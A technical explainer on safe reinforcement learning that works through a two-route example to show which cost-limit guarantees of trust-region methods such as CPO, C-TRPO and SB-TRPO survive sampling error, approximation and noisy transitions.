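# Safe reinforcement learning with finite samples and noisy transitions: which guarantees survive

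## What do safe reinforcement learning guarantees promise and assume?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to make a sequence of decisions by trying actions and observing a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds requirements about harm. For example, a robot should walk fast without falling over, and a drone should reach its target without hitting anything. Many methods come with a theorem, for instance that expected harm stays under a fixed limit after every update to the agent's behaviour. These theorems differ a good deal in what they cover, and most depend on quantities that a running program can only estimate from a finite number of trials.

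### The constrained Markov decision process

At each time step the agent is in a *state* s (a robot's position and speed, say), takes an *action* a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state s′ with *transition probability* P(s′ | s, a). A *policy* π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the sequence of its states and actions is a trajectory. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, usually with a *discount* factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps ahead has weight γᵗ. The *value* of a policy is its expected return:

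$$V_r^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big]$$

The action value Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. The *advantage*, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better or worse that action is than the policy's average in that state.

Safety comes in through a second signal, the *cost* c(s, a), which might be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Cost has its own value, action value and advantage, with c in place of r. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is then the problem

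$$\max_{\pi}\;V_r^{\pi}\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^{\pi}\le b,$$

with both values averaged over the starting states. The number b is the *cost limit*, and the amount by which a policy's true expected cost exceeds it is the *constraint violation*. Conventions vary. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, multiply every value by 1 − γ, which turns a total into a weighted average per step. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 25 on the total becomes a limit of 0.25, so limits from different papers are not comparable at sight.

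### Two routes

A very small CMDP illustrates most of what can go wrong. On each trip, a delivery vehicle chooses between two routes. The safe route gives reward 0 and cost 0. The fast route gives reward 1, but the vehicle fails on it with probability 0.1, and a failure has cost 1. The cost limit is 0.05.

Because there is only one decision, the probability p of taking the fast route fully describes a policy. Expected reward is p and expected cost is 0.1p, so the problem is to maximize p subject to 0.1p ≤ 0.05. The optimal policy takes the fast route half the time (p = 0.5), with an expected reward of 0.5 and an expected cost of exactly 0.05.

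The optimal policy sits exactly on the limit, because taking less risk would reduce its reward. The safest policy, which never takes the fast route, lies 0.05 below the limit, a distance called the *Slater margin*. Raising the limit by 0.01 would increase the optimal reward by 0.1. This ratio, 10, is the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint, and a large family of "Lagrangian" algorithms works by searching for it. Because the optimal policy is on the limit, a small error in the estimated failure rate can put it over.

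### What a theorem can cover

The limit in a CMDP applies to an average, so individual episodes can exceed it. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives an example close to the two routes. An agent can go left as often as it likes, each time for one unit of reward and one unit of damage, and going right ends the episode. If expected damage may be at most c, the best policy goes left with probability c/(1 + c) at every step, which again meets the limit with equality. For c = 5 that probability is 5/6. Average damage is then 5, but one episode in six ends with no damage and about one in three ends with more than 5. If damage must *never* exceed 5, the best policy goes left exactly five times and then right. This requires keeping track of the damage so far, which a policy that depends only on the current state cannot do.

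Designers who care about single episodes can instead limit the probability that an episode becomes unsafe. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy (1 − δ)-safe if the state stays inside a chosen safe set for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. They object that limits on expected cost allow every trajectory to contain a violation as long as the violations are small, which is unacceptable for a car driving among pedestrians.

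The probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so keeping the expected number at or below δ is enough for (1 − δ)-safety. The converse does not hold. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, present this as a conservative approximation, useful because the probability itself is hard to optimise. The approximation can be very conservative. If 5% of episodes contain 40 unsafe steps each and the rest contain none, the policy is 0.95-safe, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 2, forty times the 0.05 that the approximation allows. In the two-route example, the two requirements are equivalent because a trip can fail only once, so the expected cost equals the failure probability.

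The strictest requirement is safety *almost surely*, meaning with probability one. With the two routes, only p = 0 meets it, and the reward falls to zero. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* for this standard where any cost is catastrophic, and reserve positive limits for soft concerns such as battery use or wear. Their costs are never negative, so an expected cost of zero implies zero cost with probability one, and the problem is still a CMDP with b = 0. A requirement can also apply at every time step rather than to a total, as a speed limit does; these are the instantaneous constraints of *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

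This literature also uses probability in a second way that is easy to confuse with the first. For Chen and colleagues, δ is a probability over episodes under one fixed policy. A *high-probability guarantee* in the statistical sense concerns the training data. Different trajectories would have led the agent to learn a different policy, and the guarantee fails with at most a small probability δ over the random draw of trajectories. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) prove such a guarantee in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. If training starts from a safe policy, then with probability at least 1 − Kδ all the policies across K updates exceed the cost limit by no more than a stated tolerance. The guaranteed probability falls as K grows, reaching 90% after 100 updates at δ = 0.001. The two kinds of probability could be combined to show, with 95% confidence over the data,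 that the learned policy collides in at most 1% of episodes. Such a result would give no assurance for the other 5% of training runs.

Guarantees also differ in when safety has to hold. Wachi and colleagues mark each method in their survey as safe during training, safe after convergence, or neither. Among the online methods for the expected-cost problem, only DOPE (2022) is marked safe during training. Wagner and colleagues claim safety only for the deployed policy, assuming that training happens in simulation, where failures hurt nobody. That guarantee is not enough for learning on a physical machine. Castellano and colleagues warn that the common primal-dual methods, which adjust policy and multiplier together, typically meet the safety limit only asymptotically, after a possibly unbounded number of violations.

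Milosevic and colleagues measure the damage along the way by *cost regret*, the sum over all K training policies of their violations:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\max\big(0,\;V_c^{\pi_k}-b\big)$$

Because of the maximum in cost regret, policies that stay under the limit can't offset those that exceed it. On the two routes, a learner that alternates between always fast and always safe would have an expected cost of exactly 0.05 averaged over training, so it would satisfy a theorem about the average. But every second policy would exceed the limit by 0.05, so cost regret would keep growing.

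Keeping a cost limit and improving on an earlier policy are also separate guarantees, and neither implies the other. *Safe policy improvement* means using recorded data to find a policy that, with high probability, is no worse than the *baseline policy* already in use, up to a stated tolerance. Suppose the vehicle's baseline takes the fast route one time in five, for a reward of 0.2 and a cost of 0.02. A new policy that always takes the fast route (p = 1) gets more reward but incurs twice the allowed cost. A policy with p = 0.1 stays within the limit but gets less reward than the baseline.

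A safety theorem applies to a running program only if the program meets the theorem's conditions. Wachi and colleagues list no safety guarantee for constrained policy optimization (CPO), a widely used method from 2017. Milosevic and colleagues say that CPO satisfies its constraints as the number of samples goes to infinity, but that in practice it oscillates around the cost limit and overshoots it, partly because its cost estimates are noisy. These two assessments are consistent if CPO has an *exact-solve guarantee*, meaning one that holds when the update uses true values, costs and gradients and solves its optimisation problem without error. Trust-region theorems, which confine each update to policies close to the current one, generally give this type of guarantee. Milosevic and colleagues acknowledge that this is true of their own method, C-TRPO. Its idealised update would never violate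 the cost limit if it were solved exactly from a safe start, but nobody can compute that update because it depends on expected costs that the program has to estimate.

### Four sources of error

Finite data is only one reason why a real update departs from the exact one. On the two routes the reasons separate cleanly.

- *Sampling error* is the difference between a true quantity and its estimate from a finite number of trajectories. A hundred fast trips give the failure rate with a standard error of 0.03, and ten thousand give it with 0.003.
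- *Function approximation error* comes from a class of policies or value functions too narrow to contain the right answer. If the software can only store policies that always choose the same route, the best one within the limit is the safe route, and reward falls from 0.5 to 0 even with perfect knowledge of the failure rate.
- *Incomplete optimisation* means that the solver stops early or steps too far. It might halt at p = 0.3 and waste reward, or land on p = 0.6 with a cost of 0.06.
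- *Model error* arises when the agent learns in a wrong picture of its environment. Let a simulator give the fast route a failure rate of 0.04. Always taking it then looks acceptable, and on the real road the cost is 0.10, double the limit. A million more simulated trips only pin down the wrong number more precisely.

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, keep the first three apart in a single formula. They study the natural policy gradient, a standard way of improving a policy in small steps, for ordinary reward without a cost limit. After T iterations, and up to constants, the shortfall from the optimal reward is at most

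$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_{\text{stat}}+D\,\epsilon_{\text{approx}}}{(1-\gamma)^3}}\;+\;\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{T}}$$

Here ε_stat is the sampling error in fitting the value functions, and it falls as 1/√N with the number of samples N. The approximation error ε_approx is the error of the best fit the function class allows, and it does not depend on N. The last term, for unfinished optimisation, falls only as T grows. The factors κ and D grow when the training data poorly cover the states an optimal policy visits. At γ = 0.99 the denominator multiplies the square root by a thousand, so even a tiny approximation error can make the bound useless, though the real shortfall may be smaller than the bound.

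*Policy-Aware Model Learning for Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) includes a further term for the error of a learned environment model. This term depends on both the number of samples and how expressive the model class is, so more data reduces the part of model error that comes from sampling. More data can also help indirectly by making it practical to fit a richer policy class or a more detailed simulator, but collecting more trajectories without making such a change reduces only sampling error.

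The same division appears in a safety bound. The tolerance that Mestres and colleagues prove has the form

$$\zeta+\epsilon+\frac{(\sqrt{d}\,\tilde{\zeta}+\epsilon)^2}{C}$$

where ε is the sampling error, ζ is the systematic bias of the cost estimate, ζ̃ is the bias in each coordinate of the cost gradient, d is the number of policy parameters and C is a constant of the algorithm and the problem. Halving ε takes about four times as many trajectories. As ε goes to zero, ζ + dζ̃²/C remains, and in that remainder the number of parameters multiplies the squared gradient bias. For a neural network this is an uncomfortable expression. Bias of this kind comes from ordinary engineering choices, such as a learned estimate of future cost in place of the observed one.

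Mestres and colleagues trained a humanoid robot and a small drone with their method, and violations stayed low. They also report that the experiments did not meet the theorem's conditions on trajectory count and step size, and that they have no tight figures for the biases. The low violations therefore support the algorithm but provide hardly any evidence for the bound.

### Kinds of noise

"Noise" can refer to different things in these papers. *Transition noise* is randomness in the next state after a given state and action. The fast route's 10% failure rate is an example, and learning cannot remove it. *Action noise* affects which action is taken. Some of it is deliberate, like the coin flip in the policy p = 0.5, and some is a fault in execution. If the vehicle strays onto the fast route on one in ten trips when the policy chose the safe route, p = 0.5 effectively becomes 0.55, and the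 cost rises to 0.055. *Observation noise* affects only what the agent sees. For example, a policy of driving fast only in dry weather fails when the rain sensor does.

Mestres and colleagues combined several kinds of variation in their simulators to prepare policies for real hardware. Pushes to the humanoid's body act as transition noise, errors in its joint encoders as observation noise, and delays in the drone's commands as a kind of action noise. They also varied friction and drag, but these are properties of the floor and the aircraft, so varying them is better understood as a hedge against model error.

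Noise in the learner's estimates is sampling error, not a property of the road, and it shrinks with more data. Transition noise increases it, though. Suppose the fast route cost exactly 0.1 on every trip, instead of 1 on a tenth of them. The expected cost and the exact optimum, p = 0.5, would be the same. But the learner would know the cost exactly after one trip, whereas it needs thousands of trips to estimate the random cost closely.

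## What is guaranteed when each update is solved exactly?

Even if a learner knew every expected value of its current policy exactly, it would still have to choose a policy it has never run and predict that policy's reward and cost from experience with the current one. Trust-region theorems bound the error of this prediction, which exists even without sampling error.

### The performance-difference bound

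The theory starts from an identity that Kakade and Langford proved in 2002. Let a new policy π′ act, and score each of its actions by the advantage under the old policy π. In expectation, the score at step t is r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), where V is the old policy's value. Adding up the scores with weights γᵗ cancels the value terms in pairs and leaves the return of π′ minus V(s₀). The two policies therefore differ by

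$$V_r^{\pi'}-V_r^{\pi}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_r^{\pi}(s,a)\big],$$

where $d^{\pi'}(s)$ is the discounted share of time that π′ spends in state s. Cost obeys the same identity, with the cost advantage in place of the reward advantage.

The identity is exact, but it depends on how often π′ visits each state, which is unknown until π′ has run. Trust-region methods therefore substitute the old policy's state distribution, $d^{\pi}$. The old policy's value plus this approximate difference is the *surrogate*, which a learner can compute from data it already has.

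A longer version of the two-route example shows what the surrogate leaves out. Suppose the vehicle reaches the fast route only by turning off at two junctions in a row, each with probability 0.4. Its expected cost is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.016. A proposed policy raises both probabilities to 0.8. The surrogate calculates the effect of each change as if the other had not been made, then adds the two effects to the old cost. Under the old policy, the expected cost after the first turn is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, so the change at the first junction adds 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.016. The old policy reaches the second junction on 40% of trips, so the change there adds 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.016. The surrogate's total is 0.048, just inside the limit of 0.05, but the true cost is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.064. The missing 0.016 arises because the new policy both reaches the second junction more often and turns off there more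 often. This term is proportional to the product of the two changes, so halving both would cut it to a quarter, which is why the surrogate works for small steps.

To bound the error in general, let $D_{TV}(s)$ be half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities in state s. A different action at one step can change which states the agent visits for the rest of the trajectory, roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. The total difference between $d^{\pi'}$ and $d^{\pi}$ is therefore at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average of $D_{TV}$. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, combine this with the identity to get an upper bound on the new cost:

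$$V_c^{\pi'}\le V_c^{\pi}+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_c^{\pi}(s,a)\big]+\frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\big[D_{TV}(s)\big]$$

Here $\epsilon_c$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. The first two terms are the surrogate, and the third bounds its error. Reward has a matching lower bound.

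### TRPO and CPO

Two methods from the 2010s turned this kind of bound into algorithms, and most later trust-region methods build on them. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first, TRPO, for ordinary reward without a cost limit. It measures the distance between policies by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π′) over actions drawn from π. This divergence is zero for identical policies and infinite if π′ never takes an action that π sometimes takes. The paper proves that the new reward is at least the surrogate minus a penalty. The penalty is C times the largest KL divergence in any state, where C = 4γε/(1 − γ)² and ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action.

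Write $M_k(\pi)$ for the surrogate minus the penalty, computed at the current policy π_k. At π_k itself the penalty is zero, so $M_k$ equals the true reward. If the next policy maximises $M_k$, then

$$V_r^{\pi_{k+1}}\;\ge\;M_k(\pi_{k+1})\;\ge\;M_k(\pi_k)\;=\;V_r^{\pi_k},$$

and reward never falls. This is an exact-solve guarantee in the plainest sense. The maximisation has to succeed, and Schulman and colleagues write that "for now, we assume exact evaluation of the advantage values".

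The guaranteed steps are tiny. At γ = 0.99, the constant C is 39,600ε. A KL divergence of 0.01 in the worst state therefore incurs a penalty of 396ε, while a change of that size can raise the surrogate by at most about 14ε. The largest possible gain exceeds the penalty only when the divergence is below about 0.000013, nearly eight hundred times smaller than 0.01. Because the steps were so small, Schulman and colleagues replaced the penalty with a trust region, a fixed cap δ on the divergence. Capping the divergence in every state created too many constraints to handle, so they capped the average over states, which they call a heuristic approximation. They report only that the resulting algorithm "tends to give monotonic improvement".

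*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) supplied some of the missing theory by penalising average instead of maximum divergence. This also gave a worst-case bound for each TRPO update. Achiam and colleagues prove a version in which one update can lower the reward by at most √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)², where ε is now the new policy's average reward advantage in the state where that average is largest. The theorem for the update used in practice therefore no longer rules out a fall in reward, but it does limit the size of the fall.

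CPO brings in the cost limit. Achiam and colleagues first describe an update with penalties on both sides: it subtracts a multiple of the square root of the average KL divergence from the reward surrogate and adds another multiple to the cost surrogate. Solved exactly from a safe start, this update keeps every policy within the limit and never lowers reward. They expect its steps to be small when γ is close to 1, however, and the algorithm they propose drops both penalties:

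$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_r^{\pi_k}\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^{\pi_k}+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_c^{\pi_k}\big]\le b,\quad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta$$

The constraint now applies to the surrogate cost, not the true one. In their abstract, Achiam and colleagues claim "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration", which is right for this update. But when they compare their method with earlier work, they say it guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training, which is true only of the penalised version.

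The TRPO bound is still a standard starting point. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) builds on it for training language models, and *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) builds on it for language-model agents.

Two recent safe methods, C-TRPO and SB-TRPO, each have several theorems that apply to different versions of the update. The guarantees are strongest for the *ideal update*, which solves the true constrained problem inside the trust region. They are weaker for the *surrogate update*, which replaces the true reward and cost with surrogates but still uses exact advantages. They are weaker again for the *gradient step*, which uses exact gradients but replaces the surrogates with linear approximations and the trust region with an ellipsoid. They are weakest for the *sampled step*, which is what a computer runs and uses estimates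 in place of all the exact quantities.

### The ideal update

C-TRPO builds the cost limit into the measure of distance. Let m_k be the current policy's margin, the limit minus its expected cost, and let m be the margin of a proposed policy. Milosevic and colleagues add a barrier term to the KL divergence, with a weight β:

$$D_{\phi}=\phi(m_k)-\phi(m)-\phi'(m)\,(m_k-m)$$

The function φ is convex and infinitely steep at zero, such as −log m or m log m. $D_\phi$ is the gap at m_k between the curve φ and its tangent at m. As the proposed policy approaches the limit, the tangent becomes vertical and the gap grows without bound, so a trust region of any finite radius contains only safe policies. This proves that the ideal update never leaves the safe set. The proof requires no bound on the surrogate because the divergence uses the true expected cost.

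Suppose the vehicle in the original two-route example currently takes the fast route with probability p = 0.45, at a cost of 0.045. With δ = 0.01, an ordinary KL trust region extends to p = 0.52, where the cost is 0.052 and exceeds the limit. With φ = m log m and β = 1, the ideal C-TRPO update stops at p = 0.494, where the cost is 0.0494. Later updates move closer to p = 0.5 without reaching it.

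The guarantee requires a starting policy whose cost is strictly below the limit. If the limit is zero and costs cannot be negative, no such policy exists, and the ideal C-TRPO update is undefined. Wagner and colleagues designed SB-TRPO for this case. Its ideal update first finds the largest cost reduction available inside the trust region. It then maximises reward among the policies in that region that achieve at least a fixed fraction of that reduction. This fraction is called the *safety bias*, and setting it to 1 gives the ideal version of CPO at a limit of zero.

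Their Theorem 1 covers finite CMDPs and any starting policy. If the safety bias is above 0, expected cost converges to the lowest achievable value. If the bias is also below 1, reward converges to the best value that any lowest-cost policy attains. The proof blends the state visits of the current policy with those of a better one. The blend's expected cost is the weighted average of the two policies' costs, and a blend with a small enough share of the better policy always fits inside the trust region. Costs therefore cannot level off above the minimum, because some update could still reduce them by a definite amount. The proof gives no convergence rate, so the theorem allows any number of unsafe policies along the way. Expected cost never rises from one update to the next, but it may approach zero without ever reaching it.

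Wagner and colleagues' Example 1 shows why the bias must be below 1. Their proof applies to the following problem with two decisions. In the first state, action a leads to a second state and action b ends the episode. In the second state, a incurs a cost of 1, while b incurs no cost and, we assume, earns a reward of 1. The best safe policy takes a and then b, for a reward of 1 and no cost.

Let x and y be the probabilities of playing a in the two states, so that expected cost is xy and expected reward is x(1 − y). Start with both strictly between 0 and 1. Zero cost requires x = 0 or y = 0, and either is at infinite KL divergence from the current policy, which still takes an action that the new policy would never take. No policy in the trust region is therefore ever safe, and CPO uses its recovery step at every update, minimising cost and ignoring reward. A recovery step never raises x, because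 restoring the old value of x would then give a lower cost and a smaller divergence, so the step would not have been optimal. Cost tends to zero, but since x never rises, reward can never exceed the starting value of x.

For very small trust regions and no discounting, we can calculate how much reward CPO loses. The recovery steps then multiply the odds x/(1 − x) by a total of 1 − y₀, where y₀ is the starting value of y. From x = y = 0.5, the odds fall from 1 to 0.5, and x settles near 1/3. Although the updates are exact and the cost tends to zero, the policy ends up with a third of the reward that a perfectly safe policy could have. An SB-TRPO update has to achieve only part of the possible cost reduction and can use the rest of its trust region to raise x.

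The example depends on the cost limit being zero, and the direction of the KL divergence also matters. With any positive limit, CPO leaves the recovery step once the cost is below the limit, and reward can rise again. Wagner and colleagues put the old policy first in the divergence, as TRPO does, but the CPO update as written by Achiam and colleagues puts the new policy first. In that order, the divergence stays finite when an action's probability drops to zero, so an exact update could set y to zero once y was small enough, and then raise x freely. However, a neural network with the usual softmax output never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, so its true cost stays positive with either order.

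### The surrogate update

An algorithm cannot evaluate the true cost of every candidate policy, so it evaluates the surrogate. For CPO, Achiam and colleagues bound what can then go wrong. If the advantages are exact and the optimisation succeeds, the new policy satisfies

$$V_c^{\pi_{k+1}}\le b+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This bound limits the constraint violation but does not rule it out. On the two junctions, an update with a wide enough trust region could accept the policy with surrogate cost 0.048 and true cost 0.064, even with error-free data.

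Milosevic and colleagues prove the corresponding result for C-TRPO, for costs averaged per step, that is, multiplied by 1 − γ. The violation is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\,\delta(\beta)}\;\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{1-\gamma},\qquad \delta(\beta)=\delta-\beta\,\bar D_{\phi}.$$

The barrier term uses up part of the radius δ, leaving only the rest for changing the policy. The bound is therefore never looser than CPO's, and the C-TRPO update approaches the CPO update as β goes to zero. As in TRPO, the guarantee for reward limits how far it can fall, because the proof works for any divergence at least as large as the KL divergence.

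At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the values that Wagner and colleagues used for C-TRPO, CPO and their own method, the violation is at most 14.0ε_c per step. For totals instead of averages, the factor is 1,400. If the limit is 0.25 per step, ε_c must be at most 0.018 to keep the worst-case violation no larger than the limit itself. This means that the new choice of action, followed by the old policy, must not add more than 0.018 to expected future cost in any state. If the new policy adds a one-in-ten chance of one more collision in just one state, ε_c is 0.1 and the bound allows a violation of 1.4 per step. That bound gives no information when each step costs 0 or 1, because the average cost per step cannot exceed 1.

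These figures take ε_c from unscaled advantages. Milosevic and colleagues define advantages with the factor 1 − γ as well, but the inequality then fails for small steps, even in a problem with a single state. The slip does not affect the method, but putting scaled advantages into the formula gives a bound a hundred times too small.

A smaller radius helps by shrinking the factor √(2δ). It usually shrinks ε_c too, because the new policy differs less from the old one. This second effect is not guaranteed, because the trust region caps the average divergence over the states that the old policy visits, while ε_c is a maximum over all states. In a state that the old policy almost never reaches, the new policy can behave quite differently while barely raising the average divergence.

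The barrier weakens as well. C-TRPO's surrogate divergence takes the two policies in the opposite order. With m log m, the function Milosevic and colleagues chose for their experiments, it stays finite up to the limit, where it equals the current margin m_k, and becomes infinite only beyond it. From p = 0.45 on the two routes, the surrogate update therefore moves to just below p = 0.5, whereas the ideal update stopped at 0.494. CPO would go to exactly 0.5. Neither CPO nor the surrogate update breaks the limit here, because with a single decision the surrogate cost equals the true cost. With two or more junctions, a policy this close to the limit leaves little room for error in the surrogate cost.

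### The gradient step

For a neural network, even the surrogate problem is too hard to solve exactly. TRPO and its descendants replace the reward surrogate with its gradient and the KL divergence with a quadratic function of the change in parameters. Here C-TRPO has its strongest theorem after the ideal update, but only for steps of infinitesimal length. In that limit the parameters θ follow the flow

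$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=G(\theta)^{+}\,\nabla V_r(\theta),\qquad G=G_{KL}+\beta\,\phi''(b-V_c)\,\nabla V_c\,\nabla V_c^{\top}.$$

The matrix G measures the length of a small parameter change, G⁺ is its pseudo-inverse, and $G_{KL}$ is the matrix that TRPO would use. The second term of G grows without bound as the margin b − V_c goes to zero, but only in the direction that changes the cost, so the policy's motion towards the limit slows to zero while it can still move freely along the limit. On the two routes with φ = m log m, the speed near the limit is proportional to the distance to p = 0.5, so the policy keeps approaching the limit without crossing it.

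Milosevic and colleagues prove that a flow that starts safe stays safe, and that its reward converges to the optimum of the constrained problem. If several policies are optimal, it converges to the one closest to the starting policy in the barrier divergence. The proof requires a finite CMDP in which every policy reaches every state, and parameters that can represent every policy. A table with one entry per state and action meets the last condition, but a neural network of the size normally used for a robot does not.

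They infer from the theorem that C-TRPO's policies never leave the safe set if the radius is small and the advantage estimates are accurate enough. They give no figure for either condition, and how small the radius must be depends on how close the policy already is to the limit. From p = 0.45, the quadratic approximation with δ = 0.01, β = 1 and φ = m log m gives a step to about p = 0.508, where the cost of 0.0508 is over the limit. The step can cross the limit because the approximate trust region is an ellipsoid, which is based only on the curvature at the starting point and has no barrier. C-TRPO then shortens the step with a *line search* until the surrogate divergence is within δ. In this example, the line search would bring the policy back under the limit, because the surrogate divergence is infinite beyond it and the surrogate cost is exact.

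SB-TRPO has a theorem for finite steps. Wagner and colleagues compute each step as a weighted average of two directions, both with the full length that the trust region allows. One raises the reward as fast as possible and the other lowers the cost as fast as possible. The cost direction gets just enough weight to achieve a required fraction of the possible cost reduction, called the safety bias. Suppose that, according to the gradient, the reward direction would raise cost by 0.01 and the cost direction would lower it by 0.04. With a safety bias of 0.75, the required reduction is 0.03. A weight of 0.8 on the cost direction achieves it, since 0.2 × 0.01 − 0.8 × 0.04 = −0.03.

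Wagner and colleagues' Theorem 2 then states that some fraction η of this step, between 0 and 1, lowers the true expected cost whenever the cost gradient is not zero. If the safety bias is below 1, the reward gradient is not zero and the cost direction does not point against it, the same fraction of the step also does not lower the reward. When the two conflict, the theorem gives no guarantee for reward. The size of η follows from the inequality

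$$V_c(\theta+\eta\Delta)\;\le\;V_c(\theta)-\eta\,q+\tfrac{1}{2}L\,\eta^2\|\Delta\|^2,$$

where Δ is the full step, q is the reduction that the gradient predicts and L bounds the curvature of the true reward and cost. With q = 0.03 and L‖Δ‖² = 0.1, any η below 0.6 lowers the cost. If L is ten times larger, η has to be below 0.06. Nobody knows L for a neural network in a simulator, so the theorem shows that a safe step length exists without telling the algorithm what it is.

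Guaranteeing a lower cost is also weaker than guaranteeing a safe policy. Repeated small reductions need not bring the cost to zero, and Theorem 2, unlike the theorem for SB-TRPO's ideal update, does not establish what cost they eventually reach.

### The sampled step

Implementations estimate margins, advantages, gradients and divergences with sample averages. None of the four papers on TRPO, CPO, C-TRPO and SB-TRPO proves a safety or improvement theorem for this case. Schulman and colleagues introduce the sample-based version of TRPO as an approximation and do not revisit the assumption that advantages are exact. Achiam and colleagues replace unknown expectations with expectations over the old policy's states, "which we presume to have samples from", but do not ask how many samples are enough.

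Milosevic and colleagues are the most explicit, writing of their barrier divergence that "we did not analyze its finite-sample properties" and leaving the growth of cost regret with finite samples to future research. They also expect policies to exceed the cost limit in practice, because estimation errors can carry a policy out of the safe set, where the barrier divergence is undefined. C-TRPO therefore has a recovery step that only lowers cost. After a breach, the version in their experiments stays in recovery until the cost falls to 80% of the limit. But C-TRPO also estimates this cost from trajectories, so it can miss a breach if a batch contains few accidents, or start an unnecessary recovery if a batch contains many.

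Wagner and colleagues acknowledge under "Limitations" that "Theorem 2 assumes exact gradients". Elsewhere they describe the combined update as "provably safe and improving under mild conditions", which is too generous. Exact gradients are not a mild condition for a learner that works from trajectories, and "safe" here means only that a short enough step lowers the cost. They rightly note that every policy-gradient method has to estimate gradients, not just theirs, but this does not extend the theorem to any of them. In their training runs, some updates failed to lower the cost, which they attribute partly to estimation noise.

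SB-TRPO also uses a line search, which shortens the step until the estimated surrogate cost is no higher than before and the estimated divergence is within δ. Wagner and colleagues tested the approximations behind this procedure by comparing the predicted improvements with the surrogate improvements after the step. The predictions for cost were accurate, those for reward were too low, and the quadratic formula overestimated the KL divergence, which makes the steps shorter than they need to be. These results support the linear and quadratic approximations, but the comparison could not detect sampling error, because the predicted and surrogate improvements were computed from the same samples and an unrepresentative batch would shift both.

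## Why do estimated costs lead to broken cost limits?

A learner that works from samples has to choose its policy using estimated costs. The simplest method is to treat the estimates as exact and solve the problem as usual, which gives the *plug-in policy*. If the cost limit binds, this policy's estimated cost equals the limit, so its true cost exceeds the limit whenever the estimate is too low.

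### Two routes with an unknown failure rate

In the two-route example, suppose the learner knows everything except the fast route's failure rate, which is really 0.1. It tries the fast route n times, sees X failures and estimates the rate as q̂ = X/n. With a cost limit of 0.05, the plug-in policy takes the fast route with probability

$$\hat p=\min\big(1,\;0.05/\hat q\big),$$

and its true expected cost is 0.1p̂. That cost exceeds 0.05 exactly when q̂ is below 0.1.

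With 100 trials, the learner's policy exceeds the cost limit when the learner sees nine failures or fewer, which has a binomial probability of 0.45. The policies over the limit have an average cost of 0.070, which is 40% above the limit. In about 6% of cases, the learner sees at most five failures, takes the fast route every time and incurs twice the allowed cost. With 10,000 trials, the average cost of the policies over the limit falls to 0.0512, but the probability of exceeding the limit rises to 0.495.

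A hundred times as much data therefore makes the violation about sixteen times smaller but slightly more frequent. The number of failures is about as likely to fall below its mean as above it, however many trials there are. Violations become slightly more frequent because the learner is less likely to see exactly the mean number of failures, in which case it finds the true optimum. With 100 trials, it has a 13% chance of seeing exactly ten failures, while with 10,000 trials the chance of an exact match is only about 1%.

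Overestimates of the failure rate only partly offset underestimates, because p̂ is inversely proportional to q̂. Observing five too few failures raises the policy's true cost by 0.05, while observing five too many lowers it by only 0.017. Averaged over all possible batches of 100 trials, the plug-in policy's true cost is 0.055.

The frequency of broken limits stays near one half because the learner can choose policies arbitrarily close to the limit. If it could choose only between always fast and always safe, it would break the limit in 6% of cases with 100 trials and in fewer than one in ten million with 1,000. A safety margin also makes violations rarer as the number of trials grows. A learner that aims for a cost of 0.04 breaks the limit of 0.05 in 21% of cases with 100 trials and practically never with 10,000, but it loses about a fifth of the reward.

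### Choosing among many estimates

So far the learner has estimated a single number. Suppose it now has ten fast routes, each with a true failure rate of 0.1, and tries each one 100 times. It picks the route with the fewest failures because that route seems to allow the most fast driving. The chosen route has 5.7 failures on average, so the learner estimates its failure rate at 0.057 on average. The plug-in policy now exceeds the cost limit with probability 0.998, and its average true cost is 0.086. With 10,000 trials per route, that probability is 0.999, and the average true cost is about 0.052.

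All ten estimates are unbiased, but the smallest of them is not. For any set of policies with true costs $C_i$ and unbiased estimates $\hat C_i$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_i \hat C_i\big]\;\le\;\min_i C_i,$$

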